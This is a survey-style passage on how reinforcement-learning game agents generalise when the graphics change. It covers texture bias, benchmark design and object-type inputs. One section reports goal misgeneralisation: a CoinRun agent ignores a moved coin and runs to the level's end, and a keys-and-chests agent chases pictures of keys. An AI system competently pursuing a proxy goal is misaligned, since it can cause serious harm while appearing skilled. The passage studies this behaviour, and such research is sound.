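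The networks and images are also much smaller. Song and colleagues note that most networks for this kind of reinforcement learning have fewer than a million parameters, far fewer than the usual ImageNet models have. In the largest of the original mazes, the line or gem covers one to four pixels of the agent's image, too few to show any texture.

Bigger networks don't make reinforcement learning behave like image classification either. Song and colleagues trained several networks designed for ImageNet, an image-classification dataset, on 100 levels of CoinRun. Nearly all of them scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on those levels, but their scores on new levels ranged from 3 to 6.5. ResNets scored 5.5 there with 50 layers, 5.0 with 101 and 5.5 with 152, while two small versions of NASNet scored only 4.0 and 4.5.

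A fair test of texture bias in agents would combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, as in the image of the cat with the elephant's skin. For example, an agent could learn to shoot one kind of monster and spare another, then meet a monster with the first kind's shape and the second kind's texture. Until someone runs such a test on a given type of agent, texture bias is only a reasonable guess about why that type fails.

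### Losing the skill or pursuing the wrong object

A trained agent can fail in a changed game by losing its skill and doing nothing useful, as most of the Doom agents did. It can also keep its skill but use it to reach the wrong thing, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation. The maze agent that walked efficiently to the yellow gem is an example, if its designers wanted it to find lines.

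Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the same result.

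The number of coins collected is a poor measure of whether an agent is seeking the coin, because the coin is often on the way and an agent that ignores it will collect it more than half the time. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the first agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

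Langosco and colleagues then tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. PPO also trains a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. The two outputs had therefore learned different proxies for the coin, despite being trained together.

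Judging whether an agent has kept its skill can be subjective, so Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test. It compares how probable the agent's path would be under a policy that seeks some goal, whatever the goal is, with how probable it would be under an arbitrary policy with no goal. On a simple grid, a path that led reliably to the goal's old location got a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. A path from a policy that had memorised its moves, and got stuck when its starting point changed, got 0.0674. The calculation becomes intractable in large games, so researchers still have to watch what the agent does.

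The CoinRun experiment moved the coin rather than repainting it, so it only suggests a risk for redrawn games. The Doom room contained nothing to pursue except the monster, so a confused agent could only fire at random or stand still. In a room with more objects, new artwork might make something harmless look like the old target. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent has to collect keys to open chests, and the keys it already holds appear in a corner of the screen. The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures of keys and left the remaining chests unopened.

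This kind of failure can also do more damage. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that has lost its skill can only cause accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause arbitrarily bad outcomes.

### Salient features and earlier training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which feature an agent uses when the reward doesn't decide it. They used mazes whose goal objects had one of three colours and one of four shapes. They trained 12 agents on a single goal each, then trained copies of those agents on a second goal, which gave 108 agents in all. They tested each agent for 100 episodes on every possible pair from a set of 24 objects, which included colours and shapes the agent had never seen.

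The agents' choices were consistent, although nothing in their training required it. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in pairs they had held back. Excluding near-ties, about 90 per cent of these predictions were correct.

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and the cross was the most influential shape. An agent trained on a red cross chose crosses of other colours much more often than other red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond did the opposite. Black had the least influence of all, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

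Brown and Young describe this with a small model. Each object has a list φ of its features, and the value an agent places on the object is φ · Sw. The vector w holds ten numbers that change during training, and the matrix S, which is the same for all agents, determines how quickly each feature gains value. Training on a goal with features φ_g moves w in the direction Sᵀφ_g until the goal's own value reaches a fixed level. If w starts at zero, the value of any other object, as a fraction of the goal's value, is

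φ · SSᵀφ_g / (φ_g · SSᵀφ_g).

With Brown and Young's fitted values, training on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63 per cent of the goal's value and a red diamond about 29 per cent. If the game's designers then painted the cross blue and added a red diamond as decoration, under the model the agent would usually go for the cross.

Features of an agent's first goal also kept much of their influence after training on a second goal, even if the second goal didn't have them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and limited how much it learned to prefer the new one. For instance, an agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross ended up with a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. This makes sense if heading for red things already earned most of the reward, leaving the network little error to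 learn from. The order of training seems to matter less overall, since a version of the model without it predicted choices almost as well.

The greater influence of shape seems to contradict the agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line, but the experiments used different networks, colours and object sizes, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one of them. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, although the 100 yellow-line agents show how much the random seed can matter. Averaging over the many combinations they tested partly makes up for this, but not for claims about a single agent. These results don't show that agents in general prefer shape or colour.

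### What people bring to a new game

People cope with new artwork partly because they already know a lot about what things look like. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this helps. They designed a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door, and then redrew it in several ways without changing its structure or rewards. Each version had 120 players, who received no explanation of the goal. These are the averages:

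| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures, such as enemies drawn as coins | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks of different colours | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Empty space filled with platform-like textures | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
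| As above, with every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |

Dubey and colleagues found that players took more than twice as long to finish a game when they couldn't tell what the objects were. The game was even harder when players couldn't tell which things were objects at all. With all these clues removed, players needed about 20 minutes and died about 40 times, and many gave up.

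Familiar appearances can mislead people too. In a simple game with a robot and a princess, 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Dubey and colleagues also trained agents from scratch on altered versions of a smaller game, because the full game was too hard for the agents. Plain blocks, decoys and textured backgrounds didn't significantly change how long training took. Only the version in which similar things looked different slowed the agents down, and they needed nearly twice as many interactions. The researchers' explanation is that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so whatever it learns about one platform carries over to others that look the same. Each figure is a mean over five successful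 runs, so the comparison doesn't show whether some versions made training fail more often.

### Why relearning is easier than transfer

New artwork hardly affected most of these agents, but this need not contradict the Doom results, because the two experiments measure different things. Dubey and colleagues trained a new agent for each version and measured how long learning took. The Doom agents had to play the other rooms with the weights they had learned in their own.

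A photographic negative makes the difference easy to see. Let x be the grey values in a small patch of the image, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A filter with weights w and constant b computes w · x + b. In the negative, the patch becomes 1 − x, and the same filter computes

w · (1 − x) + b = −w · x + b + Σw,

where Σw is the sum of the weights. The filter now responds most to patches that used to produce its weakest response, and every later layer receives the wrong numbers.

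A network trained from scratch should learn from negative images about as easily as from the originals. If a filter has weights w and constant b, a filter with weights −w and constant b + Σw gives exactly the same output on the negative as the first gives on the original, and initial weights are usually as likely to be negative as positive. Changing only the first layer of a trained network in this way would restore its old policy, apart from effects at the edges of the image, but the weights don't change in a zero-shot evaluation.

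The human results don't measure zero-shot transfer either. Each person played only one version and finished it once, so nobody played a redrawn version of a game they had already mastered. The players were learning a new game, with or without help from what they knew about ladders, keys and spikes. The study shows that this knowledge greatly speeds up learning, but it doesn't show how much worse a skilled player does when the pictures change.

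## How visual generalisation is measured

Researchers can judge an agent's vision from its score in a game with changed graphics only if the rest of the game stays the same. Many older tests also changed the layout or the rules. Several recent test suites change one visual feature at a time, which makes the causes of failures easier to find.

### What a sound test keeps fixed

A sound test changes the rendering and nothing else. *KAGE-Bench* gives a short proof of why this works. Suppose the agent chooses action a with probability π(a | o) when it sees the picture o. Under appearance c, the state s produces the picture f_c(s), so the agent in effect follows a policy on states:

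π_c(a | s) = π(a | f_c(s)).

If a state can produce several pictures, π_c averages over them. Changing the appearance from c to c′ replaces π_c with π_c′ but does not change the game. The generalisation gap is the difference in return between π_c and π_c′ in the same game. The same applies to anything else researchers measure during an episode, such as the distance the agent travels.

Confirming that only appearance has changed takes some care in a three-dimensional simulator. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) redrew simulated houses in which agents had to find an object. They loaded nearly every redrawn house three times and checked that the agent could reach the same floor positions, including all the starting positions, and that the number of goal objects was unchanged. Even so, swapping a piece of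 furniture for another of the same type alters its shape as well as its surface, and a new fridge changed the length of the agent's route by up to 0.49 metres.

### Earlier test suites

Most of the earlier suites came from continuous control, in which an agent moves the joints of a simulated robot. With the DeepMind Control generalisation benchmark (2021), researchers train an agent on the plain scene and test it with random colours or with a video playing behind the robot. The Distracting Control Suite, from the same year, has separate settings for a few distractions, but its simulator is too slow to compare many settings one by one.

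The RL-ViGen benchmark (2023) covers walking, manipulation, navigation and driving, and varies textures, lighting, viewpoints, layouts and the robot's own body. A new layout or body changes the task itself, so only part of RL-ViGen tests how agents handle changes in appearance.

### One visual feature at a time

*KAGE-Bench* uses a simple platform game in which the agent runs and jumps to the right. It gains reward for covering new ground and loses reward for jumping, for standing still and for each time step. The suite has 34 pairs of training and test appearances, and exactly one visual setting differs within each pair. For every pair, the researchers trained ten PPO agents for 25 million steps each.

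The table gives the average results for six groups of changes. An agent succeeds if it covers 490 units, nearly the full distance of an optimal run.

| What changed | Success, training appearance | Success, test appearance | Success lost | Distance lost | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters over the whole image | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 11.7% | 448 |
| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 20.8% | 501 |
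| Colour of the platforms | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4.0% | 161 |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 30.5% | 818 |
| Distractors | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 4.0% | 129 |
| The agent's own character | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 2.4% | 116 |

Results vary widely within each group. Agents lost an average of 53.3 per cent of their success across the ten background pairs. In the five pairs where they trained against plain black, they lost between 92 and 99 per cent when the background changed. In the other five, where they trained against pictures or several colours, they lost at most 19 per cent.

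The effects of distractors vary just as much. Adding 27 kinds of other characters to the scene made no difference to success, but adding seven copies of the agent's own shape and colour cut it by 92 per cent. Part of that loss may be unavoidable, because the agent sees one frame at a time, and if nothing in the frame distinguishes its circle from the copies, no policy could play perfectly. The three lighting changes had more similar effects, cutting success by 71 to 96 per cent.

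The researchers chose the 34 pairs after a pilot study with the same kind of PPO agent, and deliberately kept some easy ones. They warn against reading the results as a universal ranking of difficulty. A different selection or a milder filter could easily change the order.

### Distance, return and success

Of the six changes, a new background harms performance the most when measured by distance or return, but ranks fourth when measured by success. Researchers who report only one of these measures could therefore reach different conclusions about the same agents.

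The distance and success metrics disagree partly because an episode counts as a success only if the agent covers a set distance. If that threshold were between 480 and 495 units, an agent that covered 495 units in every training episode and 480 in every test episode would lose 3 per cent of its distance and all of its success. A vignette, a filter that darkens the edges of the image, had a similar effect, reducing the agents' distance by 2.2 per cent and their success by 80 per cent.

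Success rates can also make an agent look better than it is. A player that holds down "right" and "jump" without looking at the screen succeeds in 59 per cent of episodes in this game. The trained agents averaged 56 per cent with new distractors, so their success rate alone doesn't show that they were still using the picture. Their average return was much higher, though, at −307 compared with about −5,000 for the player that ignores the screen, which loses return by jumping constantly.

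*KAGE-Bench* therefore recommends reporting these measures together. It also helps to know what an agent can score without using the screen, as with the Doom agent that kept firing from side to side.

### Atari games with new colours

Delfosse and colleagues built HackAtari, a set of altered Atari games, to expose shortcuts such as the one in Pong. It has more than 200 variations of 33 games. They tested agents on 32 of the variations, but only five of those are plain colour changes, so the average over all 32 mostly measures how agents cope with other kinds of change.

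The table shows scores before and after each colour change for three kinds of agent. Here, "IMPALA" refers to a complete training method, which uses the deeper network of the same name.

| Colour change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the agent's boxer turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: all blocks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
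| Freeway: all cars turn black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 |
| River Raid: new colour scheme | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 |

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of blocks. Recolouring the blocks hardly affected DQN or PPO, but recolouring the paddle and ball ruined their play. As in the Doom rooms, the result depends on which object changes. The PPO agents also receive greyscale images, so red blocks about as bright as the old ones would barely test them.

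### Atari games with easier rules

Most of the other variations change how the game works. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. When Delfosse and colleagues stopped all the cars, DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 and PPO's from 31 to about 8, although IMPALA's rose slightly, from 33 to 35. When they removed the monkeys and the coconuts that kill the player in Kangaroo, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0 and IMPALA's from 6,244 to 0.

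Games that have been made easier are not appearance shifts, but they have one advantage as tests. If an agent's score drops on an easier game, added difficulty can't explain the drop, as it could on a harder game.

Scores from two versions of a game are hard to compare directly, since taking away the monkeys also takes away the points for punching them. Delfosse and colleagues partly correct for this by subtracting the score of a random player. If M and R are the agent's and the random player's scores in the original game, and M′ and R′ are their scores in the variation, then

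performance change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|.

Suppose an agent's score falls from 100 to 40 while a random player's rises from 20 to 30. The agent's raw score falls by 60 per cent, but its margin over random play falls from 80 to 10, or by 87.5 per cent. Subtracting the random player's score corrects for points scored by chance, but not for a fall in the maximum possible score.

### How people coped with the same variations

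To check that the variations were easier, Delfosse and colleagues recruited people online, with at least eight players for each of 15 games. The paper gives the total number of players as 128 in one place and 134 in another. The players practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played one variation for 15 minutes.

People's scores rose sharply in eleven games and noticeably in two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. The paper suggests that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired or had memorised safe routes that didn't work in the new maze. The agents' scores fell much more than people's in that game, and most agents did badly in most of the other games.

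The comparison between humans and agents is not entirely even. The human players all played the variation last, after nearly half an hour of practice, and could keep learning during the test, while the agents' weights were fixed. Some of the human improvement may therefore come from ordinary practice. Testing a second group that kept playing the original version would have shown how much.

There is little human evidence on appearance shifts. Only two of the 15 variations, the red boxer and the red paddle and ball, simply recolour something. This study mainly shows that people adapt to easier rules, although they would probably adapt quickly to a red paddle too.

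### Redrawing a house

Srivastava and colleagues placed agents in five simulated houses, each with one goal object in a fixed place. An episode succeeds if the agent gets within 1.5 metres of the object and has it in view within 200 steps. The researchers trained 200 agents, with five runs of each of eight agent types in each house. They then tested each agent from the same 25 starting positions before and after redrawing its house.

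The tests changed six parts of the scene, singly and in combination: the surfaces of the walls, floors and ceilings, the lighting, the sky outside, the goal object, the other objects, and clutter. Success in the original houses averaged 0.94 across the agent types. Clutter did not change this average. Lighting lowered it to 0.92, other objects to 0.90, the sky to 0.89 and the goal object to 0.86, while new surfaces lowered it most, to 0.66.

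Lighting was among the worst changes in *KAGE-Bench* and among the mildest here. But lighting can change in very different ways, so neither result shows how agents cope with new lighting in general. In the houses, new lighting shifted the distribution of colour values by less than 6 points on a scale of 0 to 255.

The next table gives success rates by agent type. I-JEPA, MAE and DINOv2 are encoders that other researchers trained on large image collections. Their weights stayed fixed here. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn to predict the consequences of actions.

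| Agent | Original | New goal object | New surfaces | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| PPO, image colours varied in training | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| PPO with I-JEPA | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| PPO with MAE | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| PPO with DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
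| TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The goal column covers only four houses because the simulator had no replacement of the right size for one of the beds. The first three columns leave out five DreamerV3 runs that never learned their original house.

Results differed at least as much between houses as between agents:

| House and goal | All types, original | All types, new surfaces | PPO, all changes | TD-MPC2 with DINOv2, all changes |
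|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0, fridge | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| P1, bed | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| P2, bed | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| P3, bed | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| P4, television | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.83 |

With all the changes in place, PPO still succeeded 79 per cent of the time in P2 and almost never in P3. Size doesn't explain why P3 is so hard, since P4 is larger. Srivastava and colleagues made only one set of new surfaces per house, so the difficulty may be due to the house itself or to the particular surfaces it was given.

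### Why surfaces and goal objects cause different failures

A new goal object changes few pixels and shifted the distribution of colour values by only about 1 point out of 255, but it lowered PPO's success from 0.94 to 0.58. New lighting shifted the distribution about five times as much and hardly reduced PPO's success. The size of a visual change is therefore a poor guide to its effect, as it was in Doom. The PPO agents seem to have learned to look for one particular bed, much as the Doom agent from the Flat room had learned to look for one particular rectangle.

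Every type of agent did much worse when surfaces, which fill most of the view, changed appearance. An agent has to locate the walls and the way to the next room. If it has learned to do this from a certain wallpaper or floor, changing those surfaces can leave it unable to find its way, even though it would still recognise the goal.

New surfaces may also affect the agents by removing landmarks, as Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge. Each agent trained in a single house with the goal always in the same place, so it could memorise the way there and use the wallpaper to work out where it was.

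Memorised routes also make the results for goal objects harder to interpret. The agent doesn't have to signal that it has found the goal, so it can succeed by walking to the right spot from memory, even if it doesn't recognise the new bed. The other agents' high scores with a new goal object are therefore weak evidence that they can recognise an unfamiliar bed. Moving the bed as well would test this better, but the test would then change more than appearance.

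### Why the single effects do not add up

To see how the changes combine, Srivastava and colleagues added up the losses from five separate changes (surfaces, lighting, sky, objects including the goal, and clutter) and compared the sum with the loss when all five were made together. PPO's separate losses add up to 0.94, which would leave it with no success at all, but it lost 0.64 with all five changes in place. TD-MPC2 lost 0.45 with all five, more than the 0.34 its separate losses add up to.

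PPO's result is about what we would expect if each change caused failures independently. An episode that already fails because of the new walls can't fail again because of the new bed, so we should multiply the shares of success that remain after each change rather than add the losses. For PPO, these shares are about 0.63 for surfaces, 0.80 for the sky, 0.60 for objects (inferred from the published total) and 0.99 each for lighting and clutter. Multiplying them by the original success rate of 0.94 gives about 0.27, close to the measured 0.29.

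The same calculation predicts a success rate of about 0.68 for TD-MPC2, but the measured rate in the same tests was only 0.53, so the changes did more harm together than their separate effects predicted. TD-MPC2 may rely on one cue when another becomes unfamiliar, then fail when both do. The effect was clearest in the house with the television, where no single change lowered TD-MPC2's success below 0.86, but all of them together lowered it to 0.31.

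The measured effect of a change also depends on what has already changed. New surfaces alone lowered PPO's success rate by 35 percentage points. Adding them after all the other changes lowered it by only 15 more, because PPO was already failing more than half the time. Testing changes one at a time can help find a weakness, but it can't replace testing them all together.

### How many runs and how many test scenes

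In house P3, PPO's success with a new goal object averaged 0.50 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35, so a single run could have suggested near-total failure or almost no effect. Scores also vary when the same agents are tested again. TD-MPC2 agents with DINOv2 scored 0.38, 0.44 and 0.50 in three tests of the fully redrawn P3.

*KAGE-Bench* used ten runs per pair of appearances, Srivastava and colleagues five per house, and Delfosse and colleagues three per game. More runs make the average for a given scene more reliable, but they don't show how the agent would do in another scene. Any extra agents in P3, for example, would have been tested on the same repaint.

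### Tuning on the test appearance

Success on the test appearance often rises and falls during training, so the result depends on when researchers measure it. *KAGE-Bench* therefore tests each agent repeatedly and keeps its best value, to find out whether the agent can close the gap at any point in training.

The method tends to overestimate how well an agent would do in practice, because nobody could pick the best moment without seeing the test appearance. Chance also inflates the result. If an agent's true success rate stays at 10 per cent throughout training and researchers test it 20 times with 128 episodes each time, the best of the 20 results would typically be about 15 per cent. The suite also takes the best value of each metric separately, so the distance, success and return in its tables may come from different moments in training.

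The length of training can matter as much as the method. Srivastava and colleagues compared plain PPO with PPO trained on varied image colours, in houses with every change except clutter. The colour-trained agents were ahead by 20 percentage points after 150,000 steps but by only 6 after 300,000, when the two types' drops in success no longer differed reliably. The longer training raised the colour-trained agents' success in the original houses from 0.84 to 0.93 but lowered it in the redrawn ones from 0.47 to 0.35.

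Tuning can also happen across many studies. Delfosse and colleagues warn that as their suite becomes popular, researchers may develop agents that cope with its particular variations and little else. Holding back some appearances until the method, settings and stopping time are final would guard against this.

### Small gaps from poor training

A weak agent can appear robust. Across all 25 of its runs, DreamerV3's success rate fell from 0.77 in the original houses to 0.67 with every change in place, a gap of 10 points. TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 fell from 0.99 to 0.83, a gap of 16 points. DreamerV3 has the smaller gap but the lower success rate in both conditions.

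The method's score in the original house is low mainly because five runs never learned the task. Among the runs that did learn, new surfaces alone lowered success from 0.91 to 0.71. Srivastava and colleagues leave out the failed runs when they compare a changed house with the original, which gives a fairer measure of how much the change lowers success. Anyone choosing a method would still want to know that one run in five failed to learn the task.

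## Replacing pixels with object types

Serafim and colleagues suggested that their Doom agents would cope better with new textures if they learned concepts such as enemy and background. One way to do this is object-type abstraction, which represents a scene by the type and position of its objects, such as enemy, wall and floor, and leaves out what they look like. An added step identifies the objects in the image and passes only their types and positions to the policy.

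### When a policy transfers exactly

Write φ for the map from an image to its description. The description can be a list with one entry per object, such as

(enemy, x = 20, y = 22, width = 6, height = 9),

or a grid in which every cell holds a type. If each cell is a single pixel, the grid is a semantic segmentation.

For the Doom room, a very coarse grid is enough. Divide the agent's view into seven columns, and label a column "enemy" if it contains the monster and "wall" if it doesn't. With the monster two columns left of centre, the row reads

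wall, enemy, wall, wall, wall, wall, wall.

The row is the same in Basic and Caco, which differ only in how the monster looks. An agent that receives only this row can't tell the two scenes apart, so it plays them the same way.

In general, a policy that acts on φ(o) instead of the image o transfers exactly from appearance c to appearance c′ if

φ(f_c(s)) = φ(f_c′(s)) for every state s the agent can reach.

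The policy then gives every action the same probability under both appearances, so its generalisation gap is zero. This holds for any policy that acts on φ(o), even one that performs badly.

If the descriptions differ only occasionally, the loss is limited. Suppose the probability that the two appearances give different descriptions is at most ε at each step of play under c. If both versions use the same random choices, the two games stay identical until the first mismatch, and the probability of any mismatch over H steps is at most Hε. If the best and worst possible returns are R points apart, the expected returns differ by at most RHε. In the Doom room R is 440, so a 1 per cent chance of mismatch at each of ten decisions lowers the expected return by at most 44 points. This limit is not useful for errors that happen every time, such as never labelling a Cacodemon as an enemy.

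A useful map must give different descriptions to states that call for different actions, as well as transfer. A map that labels everything "thing" transfers perfectly, but no agent could use it to find the monster. Whoever chooses the types therefore has to decide in advance which visual differences matter.

### Earlier work on objects in reinforcement learning

The idea predates learning from pixels with deep networks. Davidson and Lake's *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mentions that in 2008 Diuk, Cohen and Littman reformulated the Markov decision process in terms of objects and their interactions, which is known as an object-oriented decision process. If an agent and a monster can each stand in ten places, an ordinary table has 100 states. A rule about objects, such as "a shot kills an enemy straight ahead", covers many of them.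 Schema Networks, which Kansky and colleagues introduced in 2017, reason and plan with objects of this kind.

Deep symbolic reinforcement learning (Garnelo et al., 2016) combined this idea with neural networks. A network turned the image into symbols, a symbolic layer processed each symbol in a separate stream, and a decision module merged the streams using heuristics.

Badreddine and Spranger (2019), in *Injecting Prior Knowledge for Transfer Learning into Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, applied object types to games that look different but have the same meaning. In their game, the agent moves around a five-by-five grid containing circles, squares and crosses, gaining a point for each object of the target type and losing one for each object of the type it should avoid. They drew the game in four colour schemes: black objects on white, white on black, red on blue and blue on red.

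Badreddine and Spranger first trained detectors to find the objects and fill in one five-by-five map per object type. The agent, a variant of DQN, received these maps together with the image. They changed the colours at regular intervals and let training continue. An agent with only the image had to relearn the game after every change. The agent with the type maps also lost performance at first, but the drops became smaller with each change.

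The early drops are expected for an agent that receives both the image and the maps. Under a single colour scheme, both indicate the right move equally well, so the network can rely on either or both. When the colours change, only the maps keep their meaning, and further changes push the network towards them. If the agent had received only the maps, and the detectors had stayed correct, a colour change would have made no difference.

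A second experiment kept the colours and changed which shapes were targets. Type maps did not help here, because the agent had to collect circles in one version and avoid them in the next. Performance improved when the researchers also gave the agent maps labelled "go to" and "avoid", which a separate network computed from rules they had written for each version. Types such as "circle" stay useful when colours change, but a change of targets calls for types such as "go to", and someone has to write the rules for assigning them in each new version.

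### An alien among the fish

In Frostbite, an Atari game, the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, eats fish for bonus points and avoids dangerous animals. Davidson and Lake trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on this game with eight masks, each marking where objects of one type were. They computed the masks from the colours and positions of pixels.

The table gives mean scores and standard errors over ten runs, after the equivalent of one and seven days of continuous human play.

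| Input | Day 1 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 2,443 ± 661 | 9,748 ± 1,652 |
| Pixels and eight masks | 2,352 ± 617 | 14,277 ± 1,282 |
| Eight masks only | 2,428 ± 612 | 14,698 ± 2,038 |
| Pixels and one mask for all moving objects | 4,426 ± 585 | 13,169 ± 1,209 |

The masks raised the final score substantially, but most of the gain may come from knowing where the objects are rather than what type they are. An agent with a single mask for everything that moves did nearly as well after a week and better on the first day.

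The types did affect how the agents evaluated unfamiliar objects. Davidson and Lake surrounded the player with copies of an alien from Space Invaders and recorded how much reward the networks predicted. Agents with the eight masks reacted to the aliens much as they did to fish when the aliens were in the mask for edible animals, and much as they did to crabs when the aliens were in the mask for dangerous animals. The alien's appearance had little effect on the agents that also received pixels. Agents with only pixels predicted a bad outcome in every case, even when the surrounding animals were ordinary fish.

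The Doom agent from the Flat room would have needed something like this, since it ignored every monster but its own blue rectangle. But the researchers assigned the aliens' types themselves, and they measured predictions rather than play.

### From masks to lists

A network can receive object types in several forms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) compared five of them with ordinary pixels in Atari games. They call the masking approach OCCAM, and it begins with a rectangular box around each object.

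| Form | What the agent receives | What new artwork can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Object masks | The original pixels inside the boxes, and nothing elsewhere | The look of the objects |
| Binary masks | White boxes on black | The size of the boxes |
| Class masks | Boxes filled with one shade per type | The size of the boxes |
| Planes | A separate black-and-white image for each type | The size of the boxes |
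| Symbolic list | Numbers for each object's position, size and other properties | The size, and any property that describes looks |

The last column assumes that every object still gets the right type. Object masks abstract very little because they remove only the background. Binary masks keep only each object's position and size, so a monster and a first-aid kit with bounding boxes of the same size look the same.

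Class masks restore the object types but represent each one as a shade, so shrinking the image can mix up the types. If walls have the value 1 and first-aid kits the value 3, averaging two neighbouring pixels can give 2, the value for a different type. Huang (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation*, suspects that colour-coded labels and shrinking limited the results of an earlier Doom study in this way. Planes avoid the problem because each type has its own image, but the input grows with the number of types. In Blüml and colleagues' experiments, agents using planes took 6 to 10 hours to train per run, compared with 2 to 4 for those using the other masks.

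A symbolic list is the most compact form, but it loses the layout of a picture. When a ball is about to hit a paddle, a convolutional filter can directly detect that the two are next to each other in an image, whereas a network given a list has to work this out by comparing coordinates.

### Recoloured Atari games

Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents with each form of input on the original versions of 12 Atari games, then tested them in altered versions without further training. The table gives their scores before and after changes to only the artwork. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results from three agents playing ten games each.

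| Change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: red player, blue enemy | 96.3 → −2.4 | 97.1 → 76.8 | 98.6 → 96.2 | 97.4 → 96.9 | 99.1 → 98.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Breakout: red paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 271 → 289 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| Freeway: black cars | 31.8 → 23.1 | 33.1 → 22.4 | 33.0 → 33.4 | 32.4 → 32.6 | 33.2 → 33.3 | 30.4 → 30.3 |
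| River Raid: new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 8,160 → 8,164 | 7,954 → 7,995 | 3,934 → 3,583 |
| Amidar: player drawn as a paint roller | 565 → 150 | 491 → 323 | 520 → 541 | 449 → 439 | 526 → 527 | 199 → 202 |
| Amidar: enemies drawn as pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 449 → 526 | 526 → 108 | 199 → 322 |

The first five rows are close to what the transfer condition predicts. Scores hardly changed for binary masks, class masks and planes, which all discard the objects' colours. Object masks keep those colours, and their scores fell in Boxing, Breakout, Freeway and Amidar. Their scores did not fall much in River Raid, where agents using pixels failed almost completely, so the new background probably caused most of that failure.

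The pigs in Amidar are an exception. Agents with planes lost four fifths of their score, although the rules hadn't changed and agents with ordinary pixels played as well as before. Blüml and colleagues don't explain this. The program that finds the objects may have classed the pigs as a new type and put them in a plane that was always empty in training. Such an error wouldn't affect binary masks, which ignore types, and agents with those masks lost no score. If so, adding types made the agent more fragile in this one case, because one wrong label moved every enemy to a plane the network had never learned to use.

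The red paddle in Breakout barely affected the list agents' scores, but they scored only 49 in the original game, compared with 290 for pixel agents. In River Raid, they scored about half as much as the other agents. In *OCAtari*, however, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) found that PPO agents given lists of object positions performed at least as well as pixel agents in eight Atari games.

Object types don't always make learning easier, either. Schwartz, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2019), in *Language is Power*, compared pixels with segmentation maps that had a separate channel for each object type. Across several ViZDoom tasks, the maps did better with DQN, but pixels did better with PPO.

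### What types do not fix

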